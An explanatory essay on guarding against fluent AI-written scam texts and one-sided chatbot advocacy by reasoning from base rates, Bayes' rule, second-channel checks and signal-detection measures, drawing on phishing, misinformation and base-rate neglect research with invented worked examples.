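# Reasoning from prior plausibility as a defence against persuasive AI messages

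## Prior plausibility and why fluent messages raise the question

Prior plausibility is how likely a claim or request is to be genuine, judged before considering the wording and arguments of the message that carries it. Thinking about it is old advice, and AI that can write has given it a new use. Chatbots produce fluent, personally tailored messages at almost no cost, so careful writing no longer shows that an honest person took trouble over a message. One proposed defence is for readers to set the writing aside and ask how often messages of this kind turn out to be genuine, and whether a real sender would make this request in this way. Experiments can test whether people can learn to do this, and whether it protects them if they do.

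### Two ways of judging a text from the bank

In an invented but ordinary case, a reader receives a text under their bank's name: "We have temporarily blocked your debit card after an unusual payment. To restore it, please confirm your details at the link below." The grammar is faultless and the tone is typical of a bank.

People treat fluency, or how polished and easy to read a message is, as a sign of truth. *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh's review of the psychology of belief, describes experiments in which statements seemed truer in high-contrast print than in faint print, and truer from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent. This habit is usually reasonable because people hear the true version of a fact (the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires) more often than any one false version, so they learn that what feels easy tends to be right. The habit fails when someone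 can make a message easy to read whether or not it is true. Knowing about it does not help much. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and participants still found repeated statements truer after experimenters had warned them about this effect.

The other way starts with the base rate, before considering the wording. The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group, which here means the share of "your card is blocked" texts that banks really sent. Most of what people read and hear in a day is true, and Brashier and Marsh connect this with a mild general lean towards belief, but a reader who applies that lean to card-blocking texts is using the base rate of the wrong group. A reader can also know the right base rate but give it too little weight because the message is so convincing, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

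Channel plausibility is how likely a genuine sender would be to make this request by this route, at this time and in this way. Banks do text customers about blocked cards, so the news is plausible, but the link and the demand for details are less so. The FCC's *Bank Impersonation Scams*, a July 2026 alert from the American communications regulator, tells customers not to click links in such texts, and adds that no bank will ever call or text to ask a customer to move money in order to protect it. A customer who knows this can dismiss such a request without judging how well the message is written.

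People already reason like this to some extent. For *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) asked 297 Americans without technical expertise about a suspicious email they remembered. (Phishing is sending messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access.) The respondents drew on information unavailable to spam filters, such as whether they had been expecting the email and what emails like it normally ask for. The 21 IT experts whom Wash (2020) interviewed for *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* also began by trying to fit a message into the rest of their lives, and turned to technical details only after something seemed off. Because participants in both studies were recalling emails that had already made them suspicious, the findings don't show how often people have the same knowledge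 but click without using it.

Prior plausibility can also mislead. *Bank Account Text Message Scam*, from the American non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center, describes a staff member's relative who had just opened an account at a well-known bank, came home, and received a text in the bank's name about a blocked debit card. The coincidence made the text more believable than it should have been, and she nearly fell for it, but she called the number on the back of her card. This is a second-channel check, which means confirming a request by a route the recipient chooses. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a woman who ignored the link and phone number in two "account locked" texts and went to her bank's own website, where the first thing she saw was an alert about fake texts like hers. The check can work even when the recipient misjudges the text, as long as she is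 unsure enough to look elsewhere.

Official advice tends to mix the two ways of judging. The British government's Stop! Think Fraud page *How to spot a phishing email* still includes spelling and grammar mistakes in its checklist, alongside a caution that AI is making fake emails more convincing. It also recommends second-channel checks, including calling the short number 159 to reach one's bank.

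### How good writing loses its value as evidence

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If nine in ten genuine bank texts read fluently but only three in ten fakes do, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 3 and is some evidence that a text is genuine. If fraudsters start using a chatbot and nine in ten of their texts read fluently too, the ratio falls to 1. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the reader's estimate should then stay where prior plausibility had put it.

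Those figures are made up, but economists have measured a loss of this kind in job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, gave some members a one-click tool for writing cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) followed more than five million applications from before and after the launch. Before it, employers were more likely to contact workers who tailored their letters closely to the job post. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not be responsible for the whole drop. Employers relied more on workers' records on the platform, which are harder to fake, and the correlation between those records and replies rose by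 22%. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The employers on Freelancer.com discounted the prose and turned to evidence from outside it, which is roughly what the proposed defence asks of someone reading a suspicious message. Cui and colleagues suggest that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers. A reader who relies on prior plausibility will likewise disadvantage honest senders who have no history or make an unusual request. Such senders are common. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash remarks that people often deal with emails that are weird but real.

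### Who is asking, and is it true?

The sender of the bank text is impersonating the bank, so the recipient needs to find out who is really asking. Once the bank says on the phone that it sent nothing, the recipient has nothing more to check.

A chatbot that argues for one side of a question presents a different problem. Suppose a supplement company sets one up to persuade visitors that its pills prevent colds. The chatbot may be open about who runs it and cite only real studies, but leave out the studies that found no effect. Chatbots can change people's opinions in conversation, and confirming who runs this one won't show whether its claim is true. The reader can still ask how likely it was, before the conversation, that a pill would prevent colds, and how often similar claims from people selling pills turn out to be true.

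The defence is harder to justify against one-sided argument than against impersonation. The base rate of fake bank texts can be counted, and two customers with opposite politics ought to arrive at the same figure. On a disputed public question, a reader's sense of prior plausibility may be little more than an opinion. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, discuss myside bias, the tendency to judge information in a way that favours one's own beliefs. In one study they cite, it was very strong both when Americans judged whether political claims were true and when they decided what to share. Advice to consult one's prior beliefs could make the bias worse.

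Mistaken doubt also does more harm when the message is an argument. A customer who wrongly suspects the bank loses a few minutes on the phone. But Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that disbelieving a true claim often amounts to believing a false one. Someone who rejects accurate information about a vaccine's effectiveness may well come to believe that the vaccine does not work.

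### Discernment and suspicion

Mistaken doubt, meaning doubt about genuine messages, is easy to overlook in an experiment. In an invented example, people judge 100 genuine and 100 false messages before and after taking one of two courses. The warning course consists of alarming stories about fraud, and the checking course teaches what genuine senders ask for and how they ask for it.

| | False messages rejected (of 100) | Genuine messages rejected (of 100) | Correct judgements (of 200) | d′ | c |
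|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After the warning course | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After the checking course | 80 | 8 | 172 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Both courses look equally successful if we count only the scams people caught, which rose from 60 to 80 in each case. But the courses had opposite effects on false alarms, which are genuine messages wrongly judged to be scams or falsehoods. The checking course cut false alarms by more than half. The warning course doubled them, so people made exactly as many correct judgements overall as before.

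The checking course raised discernment, the ability to tell genuine messages from false ones, while the warning course raised only suspicion, a general tendency to call messages false whether or not they are. Signal detection theory, which Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces to the study of radar operators in the Second World War, measures the two separately. Discernment is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of false messages that people reject, F is the share of genuine ones they reject, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 before any course and 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 after the warning course. The measure of suspicion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower c means more suspicion.

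Equal numbers of genuine and false messages suit an experiment, but they make the warning course look better than it would in ordinary life. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 messages people ordinarily receive are false. Untrained people would catch 30 of the 50 and reject 190 genuine messages. Either course would raise the number caught to 40, but people who took the warning course would reject 380 genuine messages, compared with 76 for those who took the checking course. (Psychologists call counts like these, used instead of percentages, natural frequencies.) Guay and colleagues argue that because true news items far outnumber false ones online, training that looks effective on false items alone can do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure discernment first and then look at true and false items separately.

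They also accept that one kind of error can be worse than the other, which matters for scams. In the example, the warning course catches ten more scams but causes 190 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a successful scam does more than nineteen times the harm of a false alarm. An emptied bank account clearly does more than nineteen times the harm of a short phone call. The calculation is different for a person who stops opening hospital texts.

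Much of the research on training concerns inoculation, also called prebunking, which warns people of a manipulation attempt and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real one. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, divides inoculation into a forewarning that someone may try to manipulate people with a certain claim and a refutation that explains in advance why the claim is false. For the bank text, a forewarning would be that fraudsters send messages about blocked cards, and a refutation would walk through one and explain why a bank would not ask for details through a link. This kind of inoculation is close to teaching prior plausibility, since the forewarning in effect gives people information about a base rate. Other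 inoculations teach people to spot general techniques such as emotional manipulation. These direct attention to the message's rhetoric, which reputable sources sometimes use too.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation builds discernment or only suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) reanalysed studies of two online games and found that players judged more news false, whether it was true or fake, but got no better at telling the two apart. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no added suspicion. Stafford cautions that all 33 came from the research group that promotes inoculation, so a flaw shared by its materials would affect the whole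 pooled result.

### What a good test would have to show

A defence based on prior plausibility works if fewer people are deceived, people still believe genuine messages, and both results last outside the laboratory.

To test training against deception, researchers have to compare trained people with similar people who had no training. The best outcomes to measure are actions, such as typing a password or sending money, because quiz scores may not predict what people do when they are busy.

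The experiment also needs genuine messages. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024) reports an American survey in which about 18% of respondents fell for simulated scam texts, while 76.5% wrongly judged simulated real messages to be fake. Training that only made these people warier would address the smaller of their two problems. Training can avoid making the larger one worse. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught American adults the persuasion strategies common in false claims and reminded them that using such a strategy does not make a claim false. Belief in true claims did not change, but the average gain in discernment was only 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment with 749 people. The gain was larger, at 0.42 points, for claims that participants found unfamiliar.

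There is less evidence that the effects last. Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation's effects hold for at least a week, or for three months or more with brief reminders, and then fade. They know of few field studies, and of none that measured behaviour such as sharing misinformation. Research on scams is even newer. According to *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review of the field, psychologists are only beginning to study which educational programmes make people less likely to comply with a fraudster.

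## What Bayes' rule says about trusting a message

One way of writing Bayes' rule separates what a reader knew before a message arrived from what the message adds. It uses odds in place of percentages. If one bank alert in four is genuine, the odds that a given alert is genuine are 1 to 3. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express prior plausibility, and the posterior odds express what the reader should believe after seeing the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 3 turns prior odds of 1 to 3 into even odds. In *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom (1981) called evidence with a ratio of 1 "neutral news" because it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

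### A bank alert in counts

As an invented example, suppose that in a given month 20 of a bank's 1,000 customers get a genuine alert by text and 60 others get a fake one. A customer who knows only that an alert has arrived should put the chance that it is genuine at 20 in 80, or 25%. Suppose also that 95% of genuine alerts are well written, but only 30% of fakes are. Once fraudsters start using AI, the figure for fakes rises to 95% too. Finally, suppose that 5% of genuine alerts and 90% of fakes ask the customer to ring a number given in the text.

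| What the customer knows | Genuine alerts that fit | Fake alerts that fit | Chance that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert has arrived | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| It is well written (before AI) | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| It is well written (with AI) | 19 | 57 | 25% |
| It is well written (with AI) and supplies a number to ring | about 1 | about 51 | about 2% |

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, good writing has a likelihood ratio of 95/30, or about 3.2, before AI is taken into account. This raises the odds that a message is genuine from 1:3 to slightly better than even. AI lowers the ratio to 95/95, so good writing no longer changes the odds. The request to ring a supplied number has a ratio of 5/90, which divides the odds by 18, from 1:3 to 1:54.

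Although 95% of genuine alerts are well written, a well-written alert is not 95% likely to be genuine. Assuming so is base-rate neglect, and even before AI it would have overstated the chance by more than 40 percentage points. Even if fraudsters still wrote badly 70% of the time, a well-written alert that supplied a phone number would have only a 5% to 6% chance of being genuine.

Multiplying ratios like this assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, so that a fake with good grammar is as likely as other fakes to include a number. This is often false. Good spelling and good grammar, for example, usually both come from one careful writer (or one chatbot), and a reader who counts them as two independent reasons for trust will be too confident.

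### What the customer should do

A 25% chance that an alert is genuine does not settle what to do with it, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Say that a customer who obeys a fake alert loses £2,000 on average, and that a customer who ignores a genuine one has £100 worth of trouble with a blocked card. Ringing the number on the back of the card takes £2 worth of time and always reveals the truth. These sums are invented too. If all 80 customers who received an alert did the same thing, the totals would be:

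| | Cost from 20 genuine alerts | Cost from 60 fake alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | £0 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| All ignore it | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| All ring the number on the card | £40 | £120 | £160 |

More generally, if p is the chance that the alert is genuine, complying costs (1 − p) × £2,000 on average and ignoring it costs p × £100, while checking costs £2 whatever p is. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice for any p between 2% and 99.9%. A customer who thinks the alert is probably fake and one who is 90% sure it is real should both ring the bank. A cheap check is usually the best choice even when nobody knows the prior precisely. The customer who checks also loses nothing when good writing stops being evidence, since checking is the cheapest choice at both 51% and 25%.

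Prior plausibility matters more near the ends of that range. For the alert that supplies its own phone number, ignoring it costs about £1.80 on average and checking it costs £2, so the customer's choice hardly matters. But someone who gets several such texts a week can delete them all and save the calls for alerts that might be real.

These limits depend on the cost of the call and the amount at risk. If long waits raise the cost of a call to £10, checking is worthwhile only when the alert has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If a call costs £2 but ignoring a real alert lets a thief take £1,000, checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.2%.

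### Ten true facts from an advocate

A reader cannot find out whether a pill prevents colds by making a phone call, so they have to work out what the evidence is worth. Suppose the supplement company's chatbot cites ten studies, each of which found fewer colds among people who took the pill. Suppose also that a study finds such a benefit half the time if the pill works, and one time in twenty, by chance, if it does not. Each favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If researchers had run only those ten studies, their combined likelihood ratio would be ten billion.

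If researchers had run 400 studies, a useless pill would still have produced about 20 favourable ones by chance. The chatbot would then have had a better than 99% chance of finding its ten favourable studies whether or not the pill works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reader should go back to whatever they thought before the conversation. Checking the citations one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is accurate. The reader needs to know how many studies the chatbot could choose from, and a chatbot that can search a whole literature in seconds can choose from a great many.

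Milgrom worked out how a buyer who understands this should treat a salesman. In his model, the salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes that it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. But this result requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and visitors to the company's chatbot cannot do that. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact shown.

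Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of this model on 414 students in New York. In each round, one student (the sender) saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it. Balls with the letter A were the best evidence for red, because they made up 45% of the red urn and only 10% of the yellow one. The sender could show another student (the receiver) at most one ball, or at most three in other groups, and the receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Both knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

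If senders always show their best balls, the contents of the urns determine how much evidence three A's provide. The likelihood ratio in favour of red is 91 when the sender drew only three balls, about 13 when the sender drew ten, and 1.1 when the sender drew 50.

Receivers did become more sceptical as senders had more balls to choose from. When the only ball drawn was an A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average, almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. They were still too trusting. Where senders could show one ball out of 50, guesses were about 10 percentage points too high, given how senders actually behaved. Where senders could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders had three to choose from and 0.15 when they had 50.

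Even that much information got through partly because some senders had scruples. When they could pick three balls from 50, about one sender in six held back the favourable ones if the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. A chatbot tuned only to sell would not hold back favourable evidence.

Selection can sometimes help the reader. In theory, three balls picked from ten should be more informative than three picked from three, because a sender with a yellow urn will often fail to find three A's among ten balls. In the experiment, however, receivers barely benefited from this. Similarly, if someone with a strong motive and a reasonable amount of material can produce only a weak case for a claim, that is evidence against the claim.

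Unlike the students, who knew how many balls there were, readers seldom know how many studies an advocate has left out. In the model in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022), the receiver is unsure how much data the sender started with. Senders with a lot of data and a poor case gain by dropping unfavourable observations until what remains looks like a smaller, honest dataset. Honest senders with little data disclose everything, but the receiver is still sceptical of them. The more uncertain the receiver is about the amount of data, the more room there is for this imitation.

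A reader can try to reduce the selection itself by asking the chatbot for every trial of the pill rather than the best ten, since in Farina and colleagues' model receivers always learn more when senders have to disclose more of the same pool. It is better still to find a review by someone who does not sell the pill. This is the nearest equivalent to ringing the number on the card, although it takes longer and the answer is less conclusive.

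### Hume on testimony

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made much the same comparison in words in *Of Miracles*. He argued that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Their belief should weaken when the witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, or report a rare event. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is deceiving him or has been deceived than that the event happened. He then rejects whichever possibility would be "the greater miracle".

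In Bayesian terms, Hume is weighing the chance that the event happened and the witness reported it against the chance that it did not happen and the witness reported it anyway. For bank alerts that supply a phone number, this means comparing 1 genuine alert with 54 fakes.

But Hume describes the weighing as a subtraction, in which the weaker evidence cancels part of the stronger, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies. A lottery shows why the difference matters. Before the draw, a particular ticket may have had a one in ten million chance of winning, yet people rightly believe the newspaper that prints the winning number. Even if the paper gets the number wrong one time in a thousand, an error could have produced any of millions of other numbers, so it is very unlikely to have produced this one. The report is still 99.9% likely to be right, so an event's rarity alone is a poor reason to doubt a report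 of it.

Now suppose an email tells someone they have won the lottery and must pay a fee to collect the money. Winning is as rare as before, but the false claim is no longer one of millions of equally likely errors, because a fraudster would choose it deliberately. A sceptical reader should therefore ask both how unusual the claim is and how likely a liar would be to make it.

Hume also distrusted eloquence, which at its height, he wrote, "leaves little room for reason or reflection". He thought that, fortunately, speakers seldom reached that height, but this is less reassuring now that anyone can ask a chatbot for a persuasive text.

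### Vigilance that people already have

People can be wary of what others tell them without using Bayes' rule. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They reason that people depend heavily on what others tell them but rarely share all of those others' interests, so communication would not stay worthwhile without such mechanisms. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other but stay somewhat alert for anyone absent-minded or aggressive. How much vigilance is worthwhile depends partly on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is, as it does for the customer deciding whether to ring the bank.

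Some of this vigilance concerns the source. Listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and that judgement can change with the situation. In one of their examples, Joan is generally trustworthy on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

Listeners can also be vigilant about the content of a message. To understand a claim, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, and will notice if the claim clashes with them. Suppose a man believes that his friend Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is only 22. He knows how long medical training takes, so he has to doubt either Lucy or his belief about Gil's job.

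This is an everyday form of reasoning from prior plausibility. It takes little effort, because listeners use only beliefs they have already called to mind. Its weakness is that which beliefs come to mind depends largely on the message. Someone who reads that their bank has blocked their card is likely to think about shops, bills and being stranded without money, and has no particular reason to think about how many such texts are fake.

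A speaker can also use a listener's own beliefs to overcome the listener's doubts. Sperber and colleagues imagine Barbara, who thinks a friend has a new girlfriend, and Andy, who doubts it. Instead of insisting, Barbara mentions that the friend has been visiting New York a lot lately, and Andy may reach her conclusion himself. Barbara is honest, but a fraudster can use the same method. If training in prior plausibility adds anything to people's existing vigilance, it probably does so by teaching them to ask about the base rate when nothing in the message prompts them to.

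### Which group does the message belong to?

The figure of 25% comes from treating the alert as one of all the alerts sent in the bank's name, but the customer could have chosen another group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event's probability can change with how we classify it. He argues that this reference-class problem affects both people who define probability by frequencies and those who think of it as a degree of personal belief.

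Suppose a shop declined the customer's card an hour before the text arrived. Among 1,000 customers in that position, there might be 200 genuine alerts and 60 fake ones, which makes an alert 77% likely to be genuine. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the narrower group reflects more of what the customer knows and is usually the better choice if it has enough cases to count. A customer who keeps narrowing the group will eventually have no other cases to compare with.

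*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools are available to a bank that screens millions of messages but not to a customer with a single text.

The customer rarely needs to decide which group to use. If the text supplies a number to ring, the chance that the text is genuine is about 2% based on the larger group and 16% based on the narrower one (10 genuine alerts against 54 fakes). At either probability, obeying the text costs more than £1,600 on average, while ringing the bank costs £2.

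The choice of group matters more when the message is an argument. The claim about the pill belongs with claims made by people with something to sell, but also with claims backed by ten published studies, and claims in these two groups have probably turned out true at very different rates. Here a £2 phone call can't make that difference unimportant.

### Priors that are wrong

Strong evidence corrects bad priors. If one reader thinks a claim 10% likely and another thinks it 90% likely, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 brings them to 92% and 99.9%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them at 10% and 90%. A reader who rightly discounts an advocate's hand-picked facts therefore also keeps any mistaken beliefs they started with, such as a false belief that the pill works.

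On political questions, the mistakes are unlikely to be random. Sperber and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly serves to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce, so people who reason look mostly for support for their own side. This can work well in a discussion, where others look for support for the opposite view. But without dissenters to check this bias, as when someone judges the plausibility of messages alone on a phone, people can become too confident or adopt a stronger version of what they already believed.

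Two habits reduce the danger without removing it. The first is to base the prior on something that people who disagree could also count, such as how often supplement sellers' health claims have held up in independent trials. The second is to use the prior only once. Someone who thinks a claim 10% likely and then meets a fact with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move to 50%. If they dismiss the fact because the claim is implausible, they stay at 10%, and by the same reasoning no evidence could move them. An implausible claim can be a good reason to trust the speaker less, but a fact that the reader has confirmed elsewhere should keep its full weight.

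### Surprising truths and sound arguments

In Hume's essay, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports he hears about frost because they resemble nothing in his experience. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", but the prince was wrong. A reader who relies on prior plausibility will sometimes make the same mistake about a new disease, an unexpected inheritance or an odd but genuine request from their employer.

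They can recover from the mistake unless they began with a probability of zero. If the prince gave frost a chance of 1 in 1,000, and three witnesses independently reported it, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, he should have ended up 89% sure it was real. If two of the witnesses were only repeating what the third had told them, he should have been about 2% sure. One person can have a chatbot write a thousand differently worded testimonials, which makes independence easy to misjudge. A reader should count these as one witness, and will be far too easily convinced if they count them as a thousand.

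Readers can also be too dismissive of an argument because of who is making it. Sperber and colleagues point out that some things are believable even from an untrustworthy source, such as a logical proof. Nobody can validly prove a false statement from true premises, so a reader who has checked the premises and the steps can accept the conclusion even if a salesman wrote the proof.

Most arguments don't prove their claims, but the reader can still ask how easily someone could have made the same argument if the claim were false. A company selling a useless pill could easily find ten favourable studies among 400. One large trial that researchers registered in advance and reported in full would be much less likely to show a clear benefit, so a trial that does is good evidence even when the reader first hears of it from the company.

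The reader has to check the argument or rely on someone who has, because a skilful writer can make even a bad argument convincing. A reader who cannot check it can reasonably give it little weight when it comes from someone with an interest in the conclusion.

### An attacker who knows what the victim expects

Fraudsters can adapt to any sign that people learn to look for. If they supplied phone numbers only as often as banks do, the request would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the alert was genuine would return to 25%. Fraudsters have already made good writing useless as evidence in this way, but the request is harder to give up because they have to get money or a password by a route they control. They would gain nothing from a text that told customers to open the bank's own app as usual.

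The hardest cases are those where a genuine request would also be for money. Suppose a woman expects a £4,000 bill from her builder, and an email arrives with the right name, amount and date but a new account number. If 99 in 100 such emails are genuine, prior plausibility favours paying, and she will pay if she checks only messages that seem odd. Phishing experiments suggest that pretexts that fit people's expectations are among the more effective.

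Paying without a check would lose her £40 on average, which is 1% of £4,000, while ringing the builder on the number in the original contract still costs about £2. She would do better to make it a rule to ring before sending a large sum to a new account, however plausible the email is.

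## Experiments on teaching people to use base rates

A bank customer who is told that only one alert in four is genuine still has to give that figure its proper weight when a convincing alert arrives. Psychologists have studied for more than half a century whether people do this, and have tried to teach those who don't. Their experiments are mostly about professions, cab accidents and medical tests, but judging an alert takes the same reasoning.

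### Engineers, lawyers and taxicabs

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave two groups the same short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told 85 participants that the descriptions were drawn at random from a file on 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the file covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was of Jack, who is 45 and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

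The odds that any given man was an engineer were 5.4 times as high in the second group's files as in the first's. By Bayes' rule, a description that led the first group to answer 50% should have led the second to answer about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

The participants did understand base rates. When they had to judge a man they knew nothing about, they typically gave the correct answer, which was 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description meant to reveal nothing about a man's job. It said that Dick was 30, married, able and popular with his colleagues. The correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%, so even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate.

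Good writing is now close to worthless too as evidence that a text is really from the bank, and a customer may ignore the base rate in the same way. Telling people that the evidence is weak may not be enough to prevent this. In another of the experiments, participants read sketches of boys, written when the boys were about fourteen, and guessed what they would go on to study. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that such guesses are right about 55% of the time, and another that they are right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident in its guesses (56% against 70%), but took no more account of how many students each subject has.

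*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports how 52 people answered a problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 green ones green, but also 17 of the 85 blue ones. The chance that the cab was green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. The median answer was 80%, which 36% of the people gave, and only about one in ten came near 41%.

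Changing the witness's accuracy or the order of the information did not stop people from relying on the witness alone. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem, and combine them only if they seem equally relevant. The witness's report seems more relevant because it is about this cab, whereas the 85% is about cabs in general. In an earlier experiment that she describes, Lyon and Slovic offered people written arguments for using only the base rate, only the witness, or both. Half chose the argument for using the witness alone, although the correct argument was among the options.

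Bar-Hillel also found that people do use a base rate when they can see it as a cause of what happened. If this is right, a course on scams might do better to explain why fake alerts are so common (a fraudster can text thousands of strangers at once) than to state only what percentage of alerts are fake.

### The opposite mistake, and learning from experience

People can also give base rates too much weight. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, contrasts base-rate neglect with the conservatism that Edwards described in 1968, in which people revise their starting estimate too little. They may be overrating the base rate or underrating the new evidence, and the pattern alone is not enough to tell which. Koehler disputed in 1996 that neglect is universal. Most demonstrations of it use rare events, for which neglect produces the most striking errors.

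How people learn the base rate also matters. Sirota, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (2015), in *On Bayesian problem-solving*, distinguish between probabilities that people learn from experience and those they read in a text. People often do well with the first kind. For example, after seeing a series of patients one at a time, they can estimate quite accurately how likely someone with a positive test is to be ill. They do much worse when they have to combine the same sort of information from a written summary.

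People may not learn to recognise scams just by receiving messages, because the experiments on experience usually told participants the right answer, while someone who deletes a genuine text as a scam may never find out. Experience also applies only to the place and time it came from. Sirota and colleagues imagine a British doctor who moves to Nigeria, where diseases she rarely saw at home may be common, and who would do better to read the local figures than to wait for experience to correct her. A reader whose sense of what fake messages look like dates from before chatbots is in a similar position.

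Experience can also teach people mistakes. Shavit describes the cue-density effect, in which people judge a common sign to be a better predictor than a rare one, even when both predict equally well. A customer who has received hundreds of polished texts from their bank may start to take polish as a sign that a text is from the bank, because the two have so often occurred together.

### One test result in percentages and in counts

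A different approach is to make written figures easier to use. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed presenting them as natural frequencies, like the counts of bank alerts in the previous section. A prenatal test for Down's syndrome shows the difference. Suppose 3% of the pregnant women who take it are carrying a child with the condition. The test is positive for 75% of these women and for 5% of the others. How likely is a woman with a positive result to be carrying a child with Down's syndrome?

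With percentages, the solver has to multiply and add in the right order:

(0.03 × 0.75) / (0.03 × 0.75 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.0225 / 0.0710 = 32%

With counts, the solver can imagine 10,000 pregnant women. Of these, 300 are carrying a child with Down's syndrome, and 225 of them test positive. Of the other 9,700, 485 test positive. That makes 710 positive results, of which 225, or 32%, are correct. The two calculations are equivalent, but the one with counts takes fewer steps and makes the effect of the base rate easier to see. The false-positive rate is only 5%, but it applies to so many women that most of the positive results are false.

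McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 comparisons of percentages and natural frequencies from 30 papers. In the version they published the following year, about 4% of people solved base-rate problems when they saw percentages and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. About three-quarters of people therefore still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies.

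Part of the reason people get these problems wrong is the wording. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 British adults. When natural-frequency problems were worded as in earlier research, only 1% to 4% of participants answered correctly, little different from the results with percentages. When the problems were reworded to make clear which group each number belonged to, with phrases such as "in addition to those 12 women", between 10% and 28% answered correctly. In one experiment, 87% of the same participants could do the calculation when it was presented as plain arithmetic. Most people who fail therefore seem able to calculate, but do not work out from the text which numbers to add and what to divide by.

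The number format still mattered when problems were clearly worded. In one experiment, 23% of participants solved a clearly worded problem in natural frequencies, but only 4% solved an equally clear version whose counts started from a new total for each group. Starting from a new total hides the base rate in the same way that percentages do.

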